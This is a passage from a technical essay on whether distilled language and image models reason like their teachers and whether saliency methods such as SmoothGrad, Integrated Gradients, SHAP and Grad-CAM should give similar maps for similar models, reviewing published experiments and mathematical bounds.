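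Later work found that such imitators are harder to build in other settings. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and could not get clearly different attention weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added a second training task, predicting hidden words. With this task added, moving attention away from the original model's generally made the predictions match less well than it did without the task. Both results fit the idea that a model has fewer ways to produce the right outputs when the outputs are more demanding. If so, matching outputs should be better evidence of matching reasoning in distilled language models, whose outputs cover a whole vocabulary.

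### Equally accurate models

Models can have different saliency maps even when nobody trains them to differ. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) took the ten best models for each of 81 datasets, all within 3 per cent of one another in accuracy. In some datasets, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh out of 20. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) compared models that predict a car's next action from a description of the surrounding traffic. Agreement on feature rankings, measured from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.32 among 100 tree-based models and 0.07 among 32 neural networks. The models agreed much better on the few most important features than on the full ranking.

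This evidence bears only indirectly on distillation, because equal accuracy is a weaker condition than matching outputs. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) came closer to matching outputs in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*. They trained 100 small networks on each of three sets of measurements and 20 LSTMs on news stories, with the same data in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. The average distance between two networks' output probabilities was between 0.002 and 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared saliency maps only for inputs where both networks chose the same class.

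The networks often disagreed about which features were most important under all five saliency methods tested, but the raw distances between gradient maps were small for the three sets of measurements. Two maps can be close by this measure and still have different top features if several features have nearly equal scores. Müller's team took the variety of maps as evidence that networks can solve a task in many different ways.

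That conclusion assumes that the maps are faithful. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested this assumption on models that predict house prices and wine quality. If two models' maps have different top features, each model should be especially sensitive to the feature its own map ranks first. They changed those features slightly and measured how much the predictions moved. For SHAP, the expected pattern was missing in 76 per cent of such cases for house prices and 66 per cent for wine, close to what random maps would give. They suspect that many of the differences between maps came from the saliency method rather than the models.

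The model consistency test is meant to catch this kind of fault. But SHAP compares an input with typical inputs, which can be very different from it, so SHAP may give a feature a high score even when a small change to that feature has little effect on the output. The maps also had different top features in only 10 to 12 per cent of comparisons.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show that feature rankings can differ between good models when features are correlated. They trained five networks on synthetic data in which two correlated features influenced the outcome equally, a third had less influence and a fourth had none. At the input they examined, the first two features should have had equal scores. SHAP ranked the second feature above the first for four networks and below it for the fifth, which had the second-lowest test error. It ranked both above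 the other two features for all five. The networks' predictions at that input ranged from 9.05 to 10.05, so their outputs did not match closely.

More data can reduce such differences. Poiret's team found that SHAP maps from different models varied a lot with fewer than 128 training examples and generally became more alike as the number grew. Ding and Koehn's students had far more data than that, which should help, but more reviews would not separate the effects of "dull" and "tedious" if each review contained both words or neither.

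### What students take over from their teachers

The best evidence for the model assumption comes from Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* They begin with a linear teacher, which computes the score $w_t^\top x + b_t$ from $m$ input numbers. An independent student only has to put each training example on the correct side of a boundary, and many different weights will do that. A distilled student has to reproduce the teacher's exact score. With $m+1$ independent examples, the resulting equations have only one solution:

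$$w_s = w_t, \qquad b_s = b_t$$

In this case, matching outputs does mean matching everything else. The student's weights are the teacher's, so their gradient maps are identical too.

The examples must be independent, and the redundant words violate this condition. Classifier A has a weight of 1 on "dull", 0 on "tedious" and a constant of 0. Natural reviews contain either both words or neither, so they provide only two distinct examples, which give two equations for three unknowns. These equations fix the constant at 0 and require the two weights to add up to 1. A student trained by gradient descent from zero would give each word a weight of one half, whichever word its teacher used. In the seven-word review, the student's gradient map would correlate with the teacher's at about 0.65.

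There is no such theorem for deep networks, so Ojha and colleagues ran experiments. Their main ones used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to compare a teacher with distilled and independent students. In one test, they made Grad-CAM maps for 5,000 images and counted how often the teacher's map was more like the distilled student's than the independent student's. If both students were independent, each would be closer to the teacher on about half the images. The distilled student was closer on more than half, for both pairs of architectures tested. This count doesn't measure how similar the maps were, and like the Score-CAM comparison of X-rays, the test assumes the saliency method is faithful.

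Other tests don't use saliency methods. The researchers altered photographs slightly so that a ResNet50 teacher misclassified them, then tested them on smaller ResNet18 students. The altered images fooled the independent student 44.2 per cent of the time and distilled students 48 to 52 per cent, depending on the form of distillation. In a similar experiment with another pair of networks, images made to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The distilled students had therefore picked up some of their teacher's weaknesses and were not simply easier to fool in general.

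Another experiment used a teacher trained on randomly recoloured photographs, so its predictions seldom changed with colour. The students saw only photographs with normal colours. An independent student gave the same prediction before and after recolouring 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent for a student trained to match the teacher's outputs. A student trained to match an ordinary teacher scored 74.0 per cent, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from what the first teacher had learned from recoloured photographs.

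The most relevant result is about shape and texture. These cues are redundant in ordinary photographs because things shaped like cats nearly always have fur. The researchers separated them with images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and counted how often a network's correct answers followed the shape. The teacher had been trained on pictures repainted in random artistic styles and mostly used shape, while its students were trained only on ordinary photographs.

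The next table covers only distillation that matches outputs, because the other forms in the paper also match internal features. The last column shows the share of the gap between the independent student and the teacher that distillation closed. The teacher's score on the altered images is 100 because the researchers kept only images that fooled it.

| | Independent | Distilled | Teacher | Gap closed |
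|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled by the teacher's altered images | 44.2% | 52.0% | 100% | 14% |
| Same prediction after recolouring | 71.3% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 51% |
| Follows shape, high weight on teacher | 21% | 50% | 81% | 48% |
| Follows shape, low weight on teacher | 21% | 26% | 81% | 8% |
| Transformer teacher: fooled by altered images | 21.9% | 21.6% | 100% | none |
| Transformer teacher: follows shape | 21% | 20% | 62% | none |

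In the last two rows, the teacher was a Transformer and the student a convolutional network. The student was slightly more accurate than an independent one but no closer to its teacher on either measure. Distillation from a different Transformer also failed to make the values in the student's intermediate layers more like the teacher's, though it did make them more alike when teacher and student were both ResNets. Ding and Koehn sensibly used the same architecture for the teacher and student in each pair, although their Transformer student had only a quarter of its teacher's layers.

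These results support a weaker claim than the model assumption. Learning to match a teacher's outputs tends to make a student work more like its teacher, at least when their architectures are related, but the effect can be small and doesn't make them work in the same way. These students were imperfect copies, and a better copy might have worked more like the teacher. The shape results fit this possibility. With a high weight on the teacher's outputs, the student's accuracy fell from about 70 to 61 per cent, close to the teacher's 60, and it used shape much more, although half the gap in shape use remained.

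The gain in agreement on an ordinary test set can understate how much a student has copied from its teacher. For one pair of convolutional networks, distillation raised agreement with the teacher only from 75.6 to 77.2 per cent on ordinary photographs, but from about 13 to 31 per cent on silhouettes. A student can also agree with its teacher on most natural inputs and still reason differently.

Under the model consistency test, a student that partly resembles its teacher should have a saliency map that partly resembles its teacher's. For the image of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, a faithful map for the shape-based teacher should emphasise the outline. A faithful map for the student trained with a low weight on the teacher should usually emphasise the skin, because that student still followed texture about three-quarters of the time. The test would count the difference between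 these two faithful maps against the saliency method.

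## Whether similar models must have similar saliency maps

Even if a student reasons like its teacher, the model consistency test works only if a faithful saliency method gives the two models similar maps. Some methods are mathematically guaranteed to do this when the models' outputs are identical, but several of them lose that guarantee when the outputs differ even slightly.

### Implementation invariance

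Sundararajan and colleagues argued that functionally equivalent networks should receive identical saliency maps, a requirement they called implementation invariance. A saliency map assigns credit for the output to the input features, which can be described without referring to the network's internals. A network may also have more parameters than it needs, so training can reach two different sets of weights that compute the same function. They thought it undesirable for the map to depend on which set training reached.

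The vanilla gradient and Integrated Gradients meet this requirement. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SmoothGrad and SHAP. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) shows that every method that works by removing features, including occlusion, also meets it.

Two well-known methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. They pass the output score back through the network one layer at a time, using differences from a baseline in place of derivatives. Sundararajan and colleagues give a counterexample with two small networks:

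$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1) - 1 - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$
$$g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0,x_1 - 1) - \max(0,x_2)\big)$$

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the first maximum. If $x_1$ is at least 1, their outputs are equal, and if it is below 1, both outputs are zero. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$, but 2 and −1 for $g$. A student could therefore match its teacher's output on every input and still get a different map from DeepLIFT.

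Language models raise a further problem because gradient methods treat the embeddings as the input. Two models can give the same output for every sequence of words and still use different embeddings. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) studied the equivalent problem for images, with two networks that gave the same output for every handwritten digit. One took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their vanilla gradient maps were identical, but gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline produced different maps for the two networks.

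In the earlier example, "Europe" had the embedding $(2, -1)$ and the gradient $(0.3, 0.8)$, so gradient times input gave −0.2, mild evidence against "are". Suppose a student adds 1 to every number in every embedding, and its first layer subtracts the 1. Its outputs and gradients stay the same, but gradient times input is now $3 \times 0.3 + 0 \times 0.8 = 0.9$, which makes "Europe" evidence for "are".

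More generally, let the student's embedding be $Be + c$, where $B$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a fixed vector, and let its first layer undo the change. If $\nabla$ is the teacher's gradient for the word, the student's is $B^{-\top}\nabla$, and gradient times input becomes

$$(Be + c)^\top B^{-\top}\nabla = e^\top \nabla + c^\top B^{-\top}\nabla$$

Rotating or stretching the embeddings doesn't change the gradient-times-input score, but shifting them does. The gradient's norm is unaffected by a shift but changes under an uneven stretch. Ding and Koehn used gradient times input for their main results, so their correlations depend partly on whether teacher and student put zero in the same place. Sundararajan and colleagues found that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so zero is not an arbitrary point, and there is some reason to expect the two models to roughly agree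 on it.

### Close outputs with very different slopes

Implementation invariance covers only exact equivalence, whereas a distilled student's outputs are at best close to its teacher's. Compare these two functions for a small positive number $\varepsilon$:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + \varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$$

The sine is never larger than 1, so the outputs never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. The slope of $f$ is 1 everywhere, while the slope of $g$ is

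$$g'(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos(x/\varepsilon^2)$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the outputs differ by at most 0.01, but the slope of $g$ ranges from −99 to 101. A smaller $\varepsilon$ brings the outputs closer together and makes the slopes differ even more. The vanilla gradient correctly gives the slope of each function at each point. But that slope describes only tiny changes in $x$, and $g$ ripples so finely that its slope at one point does not predict how $g$ changes over any larger distance.

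In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add a ripple of this kind to a network's loss and conclude that two models with nearly the same loss everywhere can have very different loss gradients. They also note that these gradients are close to zero when a model is very confident, so a little noise left over from training could easily dominate them.

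A limit on curvature would rule such ripples out. Let $D$ be the difference between two models' outputs along one input coordinate, with $|D| \le \varepsilon$ and a second derivative of at most $M$ in size. Comparing $D$ at two points a distance $t$ either side of $x$ gives

$$|D'(x)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{t} + \frac{Mt}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/M}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\varepsilon M}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the slopes can differ by at most 0.14. In the rippling example, $M$ is a million, so the bound is 141, which is too large to be useful.

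Nobody knows $M$ for a typical language model, and Lin and colleagues note that such quantities take a lot of computation to determine for realistic networks. There are reasons to suspect it is large. Smilkov and colleagues found that invisible changes to an image considerably changed the derivatives at a single pixel. A language model is also trained only on the embeddings of real words, so the loss does not directly constrain how the model's output varies between those embeddings, which is what the gradient measures.

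Requiring two models to give the same labels puts almost no constraint on their gradients. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves this for binary classifiers. The proof starts with any bounded, continuous function that has the desired gradients. Adding a large enough constant makes the function positive wherever the original classifier answers "yes", and subtracting one makes it negative wherever the answer is "no". Constants don't affect gradients, so the new classifier gives the same labels as the original but has the chosen gradients everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin band around the decision boundary.

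They also trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets, changing only the random seed, and correlated different networks' vanilla gradient maps of the same input. For comparison, they correlated a single network's maps of different inputs.

| | Same input, different networks | Different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|
| Adult census data | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Tissue images | 0.92 | 0.00 |
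| Taiwanese credit | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Clothing images | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Seizure detection | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| German credit | 0.28 | 0.02 |

The results are most striking on the seizure data, where the networks were about 98 per cent accurate and groups of 24 gave a unanimous label to 94 per cent of the test inputs. Yet two networks' maps of the same input were barely more alike than one network's maps of two different inputs. Black and colleagues take such differences to suggest that the networks reach their predictions by different processes. Fine ripples in the networks' outputs could also produce these differences, and the correlations don't distinguish between the two explanations. The results also vary so much between datasets that a correlation of 0.3 between a teacher's and a student's maps is hard to interpret without knowing the correlation between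 two ordinary networks' maps on the same data.

### Integrated Gradients

When there is only one input feature, adding up derivatives along a line gives similar models similar scores. By completeness, the feature's score is $S(x) - S(x')$, so two models whose outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of each other have scores within $2\varepsilon$. With two or more features, completeness limits only the difference between the two models' total scores.

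To see how much the individual scores can differ, take any function of two features and add the ripple $\varepsilon \sin((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon^2)$. The output changes by at most $\varepsilon$, as before. The ripple's derivatives are

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\Big(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big) \ \text{ for } x_1, \qquad -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\Big(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big) \ \text{ for } x_2$$

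On the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the two features are equal, so the cosine is always 1. The integral therefore adds $1/\varepsilon$ to the first score and subtracts $1/\varepsilon$ from the second. If the original function is $x_1 + x_2$, its scores are 1 and 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the rippled version has scores of 101 and −99, which still add up to 2.

Using more steps along the line would not help, because the ripple runs across the line and Integrated Gradients averages only along it. For text, the line also passes through vectors that do not represent any words, such as the embeddings of the sentence about U.S. companies, each scaled to half its length. Distillation never compares teacher and student on such inputs.

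### Removing words

Occlusion and Shapley values do have a guarantee for models that are merely close. Suppose that the teacher's score $S^t$ and the student's score $S^s$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on the full input and on every masked version of it. An occlusion score is the difference between two outputs, each of which can be off by $\varepsilon$, so

$$\Big|\big[S^t(x) - S^t(x_{\setminus i})\big] - \big[S^s(x) - S^s(x_{\setminus i})\big]\Big| \le 2\varepsilon$$

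A Shapley value is a weighted average of such differences, so it has the same limit. Lin and colleagues prove that the distance between the two maps of $d$ features is at most $2\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. For seven words and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is about 0.05.

Distillation does not secure the condition about masked inputs, because it usually trains the student on ordinary text. The two classifiers that looked for "dull" and "tedious" agreed on every natural review, but their occlusion scores for each word differed by 1. Lin and colleagues give a general formula for this problem. Suppose a method fills in the missing words at random, and the models are within $\varepsilon$ of each other on a proportion $Q$ of the resulting inputs. If the outputs are probabilities, the models' average outputs over those inputs differ by at most

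$$Q\,\varepsilon + (1 - Q)$$

If half of the filled-in sentences look like real text, the limit is slightly above 0.5, which is almost no guarantee.

One way to get $Q$ to 1 is to make every filled-in sentence realistic by choosing replacements that fit the remaining words. Lin and colleagues call implementation invariance weak if it guarantees equal maps only for models that agree on all inputs, and strong if it guarantees them for models that agree on all realistic inputs. Realistic replacement provides the strong version. In an experiment with simple classifiers whose outputs were close on real data, it also gave more similar maps than the usual shortcuts. However, realistic replacements are difficult to generate, and for each of the two film-review classifiers, they gave half the credit to a word that the classifier ignored.

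Lin and colleagues say their bound implies in practice that maps should remain similar after "accurate model distillation". That follows if "accurate" refers to the largest difference between the models on any relevant input. But distillation minimises an average difference, and a student can differ greatly from its teacher on one sentence in a hundred with little effect on that average.

Nor do close scores always have a high correlation, because Pearson's formula ignores the overall size of the scores. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the teacher's scores across the words of one input. If no score changes by more than $2\varepsilon$, and $2\varepsilon$ is less than $s$, then

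$$r \ge \sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{s}\right)^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a standard deviation of 0.1 guarantees a correlation of at least 0.98. At 0.025 the guarantee falls to 0.6, and at 0.02 there is no guarantee. Standard deviations are likely to be small when no single word matters much. For example, deleting any one word from a review with ten damning adjectives will hardly change the prediction, so all the occlusion scores are near zero and the correlation mostly reflects noise. A good student could therefore fail the model consistency test on the reviews that are easiest to classify.

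### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad has a guarantee that the vanilla gradient lacks. Let $D(x) = S^t(x) - S^s(x)$, and suppose $|D| \le \varepsilon$ everywhere. Let $\eta$ be the random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. The difference between the two models' SmoothGrad scores for coordinate $i$ is the average derivative of $D$ over the noisy inputs. Writing that average as an integral over the noise and integrating by parts moves the derivative from $D$ to the bell curve, which is smooth:

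$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial D(x+\eta)}{\partial x_i}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta_i\, D(x + \eta)\big]$$

This identity is known as Stein's lemma, and *GREAT Score* (2023) uses it to study how robust classifiers are. The derivative of $D$, which could be enormous, no longer appears. Since $|D|$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and the average size of $\eta_i$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, the difference between the scores is at most

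$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}|\eta_i| = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.15$, this limit is about 0.05, whereas the ripple changed the vanilla gradient by up to 100. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the same kind of limit for any direction in the input space, not just along the coordinates. So if both models use the same embeddings, their gradient-times-input scores for a word can differ by at most this limit multiplied by the length of the word's embedding.

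The limit applies to an average over infinitely many noisy copies, but Ding and Koehn used 30. In the rippling example, the slope without the ripple is 1. The slope at a random point is typically off by about 71, so an average over 30 points would still typically be off by about 13. The models' outputs must also be close on the noisy embeddings, which are not the embeddings of any real words.

This could explain why SmoothGrad agreed so much better than the vanilla gradient on the Transformers in the 2021 test. But the limit is the same for all three architectures, so it can't explain why SmoothGrad agreed no better than the vanilla gradient on the LSTMs and worse on the QRNNs. Perhaps those students differed more from their teachers on noisy embeddings, or 30 copies were too few for those networks.

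Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained image networks on two non-overlapping parts of ImageNet and compared their maps for the same photograph. SmoothGrad's maps were considerably more alike than the vanilla gradient's, but they could look quite different from the vanilla gradient map of the same network. Ye and Farnia also proved that as $\sigma$ grows, the upper bound on how much a map depends on any one training example shrinks, while the upper bound on its distance from the unsmoothed map grows in proportion to $\sigma$.

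Ye and Farnia also found that smoothing made maps more stable when the architecture changed, as it does between a teacher and a shallower student. Someone could therefore improve SmoothGrad's result on the model consistency test just by adding more noise, but the maps would then describe each model's behaviour at the actual input less precisely. They suggest that the right balance depends on the purpose. Someone debugging one wrong prediction needs a map close to the original gradient, while someone using a network to learn about a disease needs a map that would stay similar if the network were retrained.

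### Which output to explain

All these results assume that the model's score $S$ is the same quantity for both models. A student can match its teacher's probabilities exactly and still have different logits, because softmax is unaffected by adding the same amount to all of them:

$$\frac{\exp(z_j + c(x))}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + c(x))} = \frac{\exp(z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

In the three-word vocabulary, the teacher had logits of 5 for "are", 3 for "have" and 0 for "is". Suppose a student adds 4 to all three whenever the sentence contains "Europe". Its logits become 9, 7 and 4, but its probabilities are still about 88, 12 and 0.6 per cent. The occlusion score of "Europe" for the logit of "are" is now 4 points higher than the teacher's. The soft-label loss compares only probabilities, so it can't penalise this difference.

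Srinivas and Fleuret point out that $c(x)$ can be any function of the input, so the gradients of a logit can take any form without changing any prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, an image network. In the altered network, heatmaps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while those computed from the probabilities were the same as before.

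Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods and Integrated Gradients located the relevant region better with logits, while Grad-CAM-family methods did better with probabilities. Good results on one network don't remove the problem when comparing two, because a teacher and a student may have different functions $c(x)$ even if nobody has tampered with them.

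Probabilities have a drawback of their own. Their derivative is

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = p_j\left(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The function $c(x)$ cancels out, but the whole expression shrinks towards zero as the model's probability for one answer approaches 1. In a vanilla gradient map that compares two answers, this shrinkage multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the correlation. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients add up derivatives from many points, so the points where no answer has a probability near 1 can dominate the total.

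The best choice for a teacher–student comparison is usually the log-odds of the predicted answer against a named alternative:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = z_a - z_b$$

$c(x)$ cancels here too, and the log-odds do not flatten out when the model is confident. For the sentence about U.S. companies, natural comparisons would be "plural" with "singular", or "are" with "is". The alternative should not be too improbable. If a student gives "is" a probability of 0.1 per cent and its teacher gives it 0.6 per cent, their log-odds for "are" against "is" differ by about 1.8, although the difference adds very little to the distillation loss.

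Saliency maps can also be computed from the logarithm of a single probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) tried this with Grad-CAM and a variant and mostly found no noticeable difference from using the plain probability. This is expected for ordinary Grad-CAM, because the logarithm multiplies every derivative by the same number, $1/p_j$. The 2021 test found nearly equal correlations for the two tags, which is consistent with maps of probabilities, so it probably avoided the problem with logits.

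### Classifiers that differ only in their initial weights

The ripples in these examples are artificial, so it matters how much saliency maps differ between real models with nearly the same outputs. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested this with BERT, RoBERTa and distilled versions of both. They added new layers, called a classifier head, on top of each model and trained it to classify financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews or biographies. Then they trained a second copy the same way, but with different initial weights in the head. The rest of the network started from the same pretrained weights in both copies, and training changed at most its last two layers.

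The two copies gave the same label to between 88 and 98 per cent of the test texts. Zafar and colleagues kept only texts with matching labels and compared the top 25 per cent of words in each pair of maps. They divided the number of words in both sets by the number in either set, so identical sets score 100 per cent and random ones would score about 14. They also compared each trained classifier with a version whose head had random, untrained weights. These are the averages over all 16 combinations of model and dataset:

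| | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and untrained head |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 68 per cent means that the two classifiers share about four-fifths of their top words. This is fairly high, but for the vanilla gradient, training the second head did not change the overlap. The part of the network below the head probably explains most of it. For a word $i$, the gradient is $J_i^\top w$, where $J_i$ describes how the lower network's output responds to the word and $w$ how the head responds to that output. Zafar and colleagues scored each word by the length of this vector. If the lower network responds much more strongly to some words than to others, those words will rank highest with almost any head, as with weight randomisation in image networks.

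SHAP was the only method for which the trained pair agreed much better than the pair with the untrained head. That fits the mathematics, which limits how far apart two models' SHAP scores can be only when their outputs are close on masked inputs. Some of the disagreement between trained classifiers must also come from SHAP itself, because it samples word subsets at random and can give different maps for the same model on different runs.

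Zafar and colleagues describe the trained classifiers as almost functionally equivalent, but they are too harsh in regarding the differences between the classifiers' saliency maps as a failure of the saliency methods. When computed exactly, all four methods satisfy implementation invariance, which means they give identical maps for models with identical outputs on every input. Matching labels on up to 98 per cent of texts is far short of that. Zafar and colleagues suggest that redundant words are one cause of the differences.

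Their next study, *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), fits this explanation. It scored whole sentences instead of words, and trained classifiers then agreed better with each other and worse with untrained ones. In almost half of the film reviews it examined with BERT, the top sentences for a trained and an untrained classifier did not overlap. Grouping words into sentences would also help with "dull" and "tedious". If both words are in the same sentence, deleting that sentence changes both classifiers' outputs by 1, so the two maps match. However, the map no longer shows which word each classifier used.

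Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, ran a similar comparison on ten BERT models that differed only in their random initial weights. They fine-tuned all ten to classify film-review sentences and compared the saliency maps of every pair. Their own method, ALTI, tracks how each Transformer layer mixes information from different words. ALTI's maps were more alike across models than the gradient methods' maps, both in which words they placed in the top 25 per cent and in how they ranked the words overall.

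This greater agreement does not necessarily mean that ALTI is more faithful. ALTI ignores the classifier head, so it cannot give separate maps for "positive" and "negative". In the comparison with an untrained head, it would produce the same map for both models and score 100 per cent. But on every dataset tested, including one on subject–verb agreement, deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest lowered the predicted probability more than deleting the top words from any gradient method.

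## How configuration differences confound the comparison

The model consistency test also assumes that only the saliency method's faithfulness affects how well the teacher's and student's maps agree. Any other factor that affects agreement is a confound. Confounds can lower agreement and make a faithful method fail, or raise it and let an unfaithful one pass. A typical student differs from its teacher in size, starting weights and training loss all at once, and agreement can also depend on how the experimenter scores and compares the maps.

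### Depth, width and attention heads

Ding and Koehn trained 21 small Transformers with two, four or eight layers to see whether the quality of saliency maps followed any pattern. At each depth they varied, one at a time, the embedding size, the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer) and the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately.

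Depth had the clearest effect. On PTB, Integrated Gradients gave more plausible maps for deeper models, and SmoothGrad gave more plausible maps for shallower ones. Trends on Syneval were similar for both plausibility and input consistency. But on CoNLL, SmoothGrad did about equally well at every depth. The other three quantities had no clear effect, and the settings that worked best in shallow models were often not the best in deep ones.

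None of these models was a distilled student, and each score in the grid describes the maps of a single model, not agreement between models. The depth trend still matters for the test because if Integrated Gradients describes a 16-layer teacher well and a four-layer student badly, the two maps will differ even when both models rely on the same words.

The trend among the Transformers does not hold for other architectures. In the 2021 test, Integrated Gradients showed the reverse for the QRNNs, giving far more plausible maps for the shallower student than for its teacher.

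Most changes in the grid also affected how well a model predicted text, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one factor. With eight layers, halving the embedding size from 512 to 256 raised perplexity from 31.38 to 41.56. The number of heads is the easiest factor to isolate, because going from eight heads to two left the parameter count unchanged and raised perplexity only to 32.63. A four-layer and a two-layer model in the grid have 28.7 million parameters each and perplexities of 38.34 and 38.99. The correlation between their saliency maps would show the effect of trading depth for width at a fixed size, but Ding and Koehn do not report correlations between any of these models.

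### Narrower students

Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, compared students' maps with their teacher's. The teacher was VGG16, a convolutional network, which they trained to name the objects in photographs. They distilled it into students with a half, a quarter and an eighth as many filters in every layer, and measured the cosine similarity of the Grad-CAM maps. Cosine similarity is Pearson's correlation without subtracting each map's mean.

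They also tried a different training loss, which penalises differences between the student's map $M^s$ and the teacher's map $M^t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \beta \left\lVert \frac{M^s}{\lVert M^s\rVert} - \frac{M^t}{\lVert M^t\rVert}\right\rVert$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary distillation loss and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The rows marked "map matching" use a version that randomly drops filters from the maps during training. Accuracy is mean average precision, a score out of 100 for photographs that may contain several kinds of object.

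| | Accuracy | Similarity to teacher's maps | Map's peak lies on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91.83 | | 80.2% |
| Half width | 83.75 | 0.705 | 72.0% |
| Quarter width | 81.31 | 0.650 | 68.9% |
| Eighth width | 76.91 | 0.563 | 67.3% |
| Half width, map matching | 86.42 | 0.859 | 81.1% |
| Quarter width, map matching | 84.47 | 0.837 | 80.3% |
| Eighth width, map matching | 80.86 | 0.842 | 79.1% |

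With ordinary distillation, similarity and accuracy both fell as the students got narrower. The narrowest student was the worst at the task and probably also the worst copy of its teacher, so we can't separate the effect of size from the effect of poor fidelity using these three rows. Park and colleagues counted only images that a model had classified correctly, which removes the most obvious failures but means they scored each student on a somewhat different set of images.

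The students also started from random weights and saw only the 5,717 photographs in the training set, whereas the teacher started from weights trained on ImageNet. Park and colleagues do not report a full-width student trained from random weights, so it is unclear how much of the drop from perfect similarity to 0.705 comes from halving the width.

Nor is a cosine of 0.563 as high as it sounds. Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so even unrelated maps have a positive cosine. For two maps whose scores are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about

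$$\frac{(1/2)^2}{1/3} = 0.75$$

Real Grad-CAM maps contain many zeros, which lowers this baseline. Without maps from an independent student, the baseline for this experiment is unknown.

Park and colleagues interpret the drop as a real change in the students. They argue that a small network lacks the capacity to learn the teacher's procedure and relies instead on shortcuts that make little sense to people. If they are right, Grad-CAM described the students correctly, and the model consistency test would have wrongly attributed a difference between the networks to a fault in the method. Results from three other saliency methods support this interpretation, since their maps for the narrowest student also overlapped less with the object.

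They also checked Grad-CAM by deleting the pixels it scored highest and training a separate classifier on what remained. This lowered the classifier's score more than deleting random pixels did. The highlighted pixels therefore help identify the object, but testing a separate classifier can't show which pixels the student used. Another explanation is that Grad-CAM works less well on narrow networks, because it adds up fewer filters and the total may be noisier.

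Map matching changed the results a great deal, although it altered only the loss and left the teacher, the student's architecture and the saliency method the same. An eighth-width student trained this way was less accurate than the ordinary half-width student, yet its maps were closer to the teacher's. Its published cosine of 0.842 may be a misprint, because a second distance measure that follows the cosine closely in the other rows suggests about 0.81, but even that is far above 0.563.

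Training the students to match the teacher's Grad-CAM maps may have made them reach their predictions more as the teacher does. The narrowest student became more accurate, and its maps from the three other methods also improved, although the loss used only Grad-CAM. But a high Grad-CAM score on the model consistency test would be weak evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful, because the loss rewarded the students for matching those maps.

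### Large and small models of one family

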